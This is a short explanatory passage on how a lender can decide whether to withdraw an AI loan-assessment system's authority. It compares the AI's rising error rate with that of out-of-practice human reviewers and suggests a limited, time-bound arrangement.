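Before permanently withdrawing the AI's authority, the lender should compare the AI with whoever would take over. Suppose the AI's error rate rises from 6 to 10 percent. If the reviewers are out of practice and get 12 percent wrong, giving them every application would lead to more errors. The lender could instead limit the AI to the loans it still handles well and fix its performance on the rest, while the reviewers practice on old cases. It should also set a date to review this temporary arrangement, which may otherwise become permanent by default.
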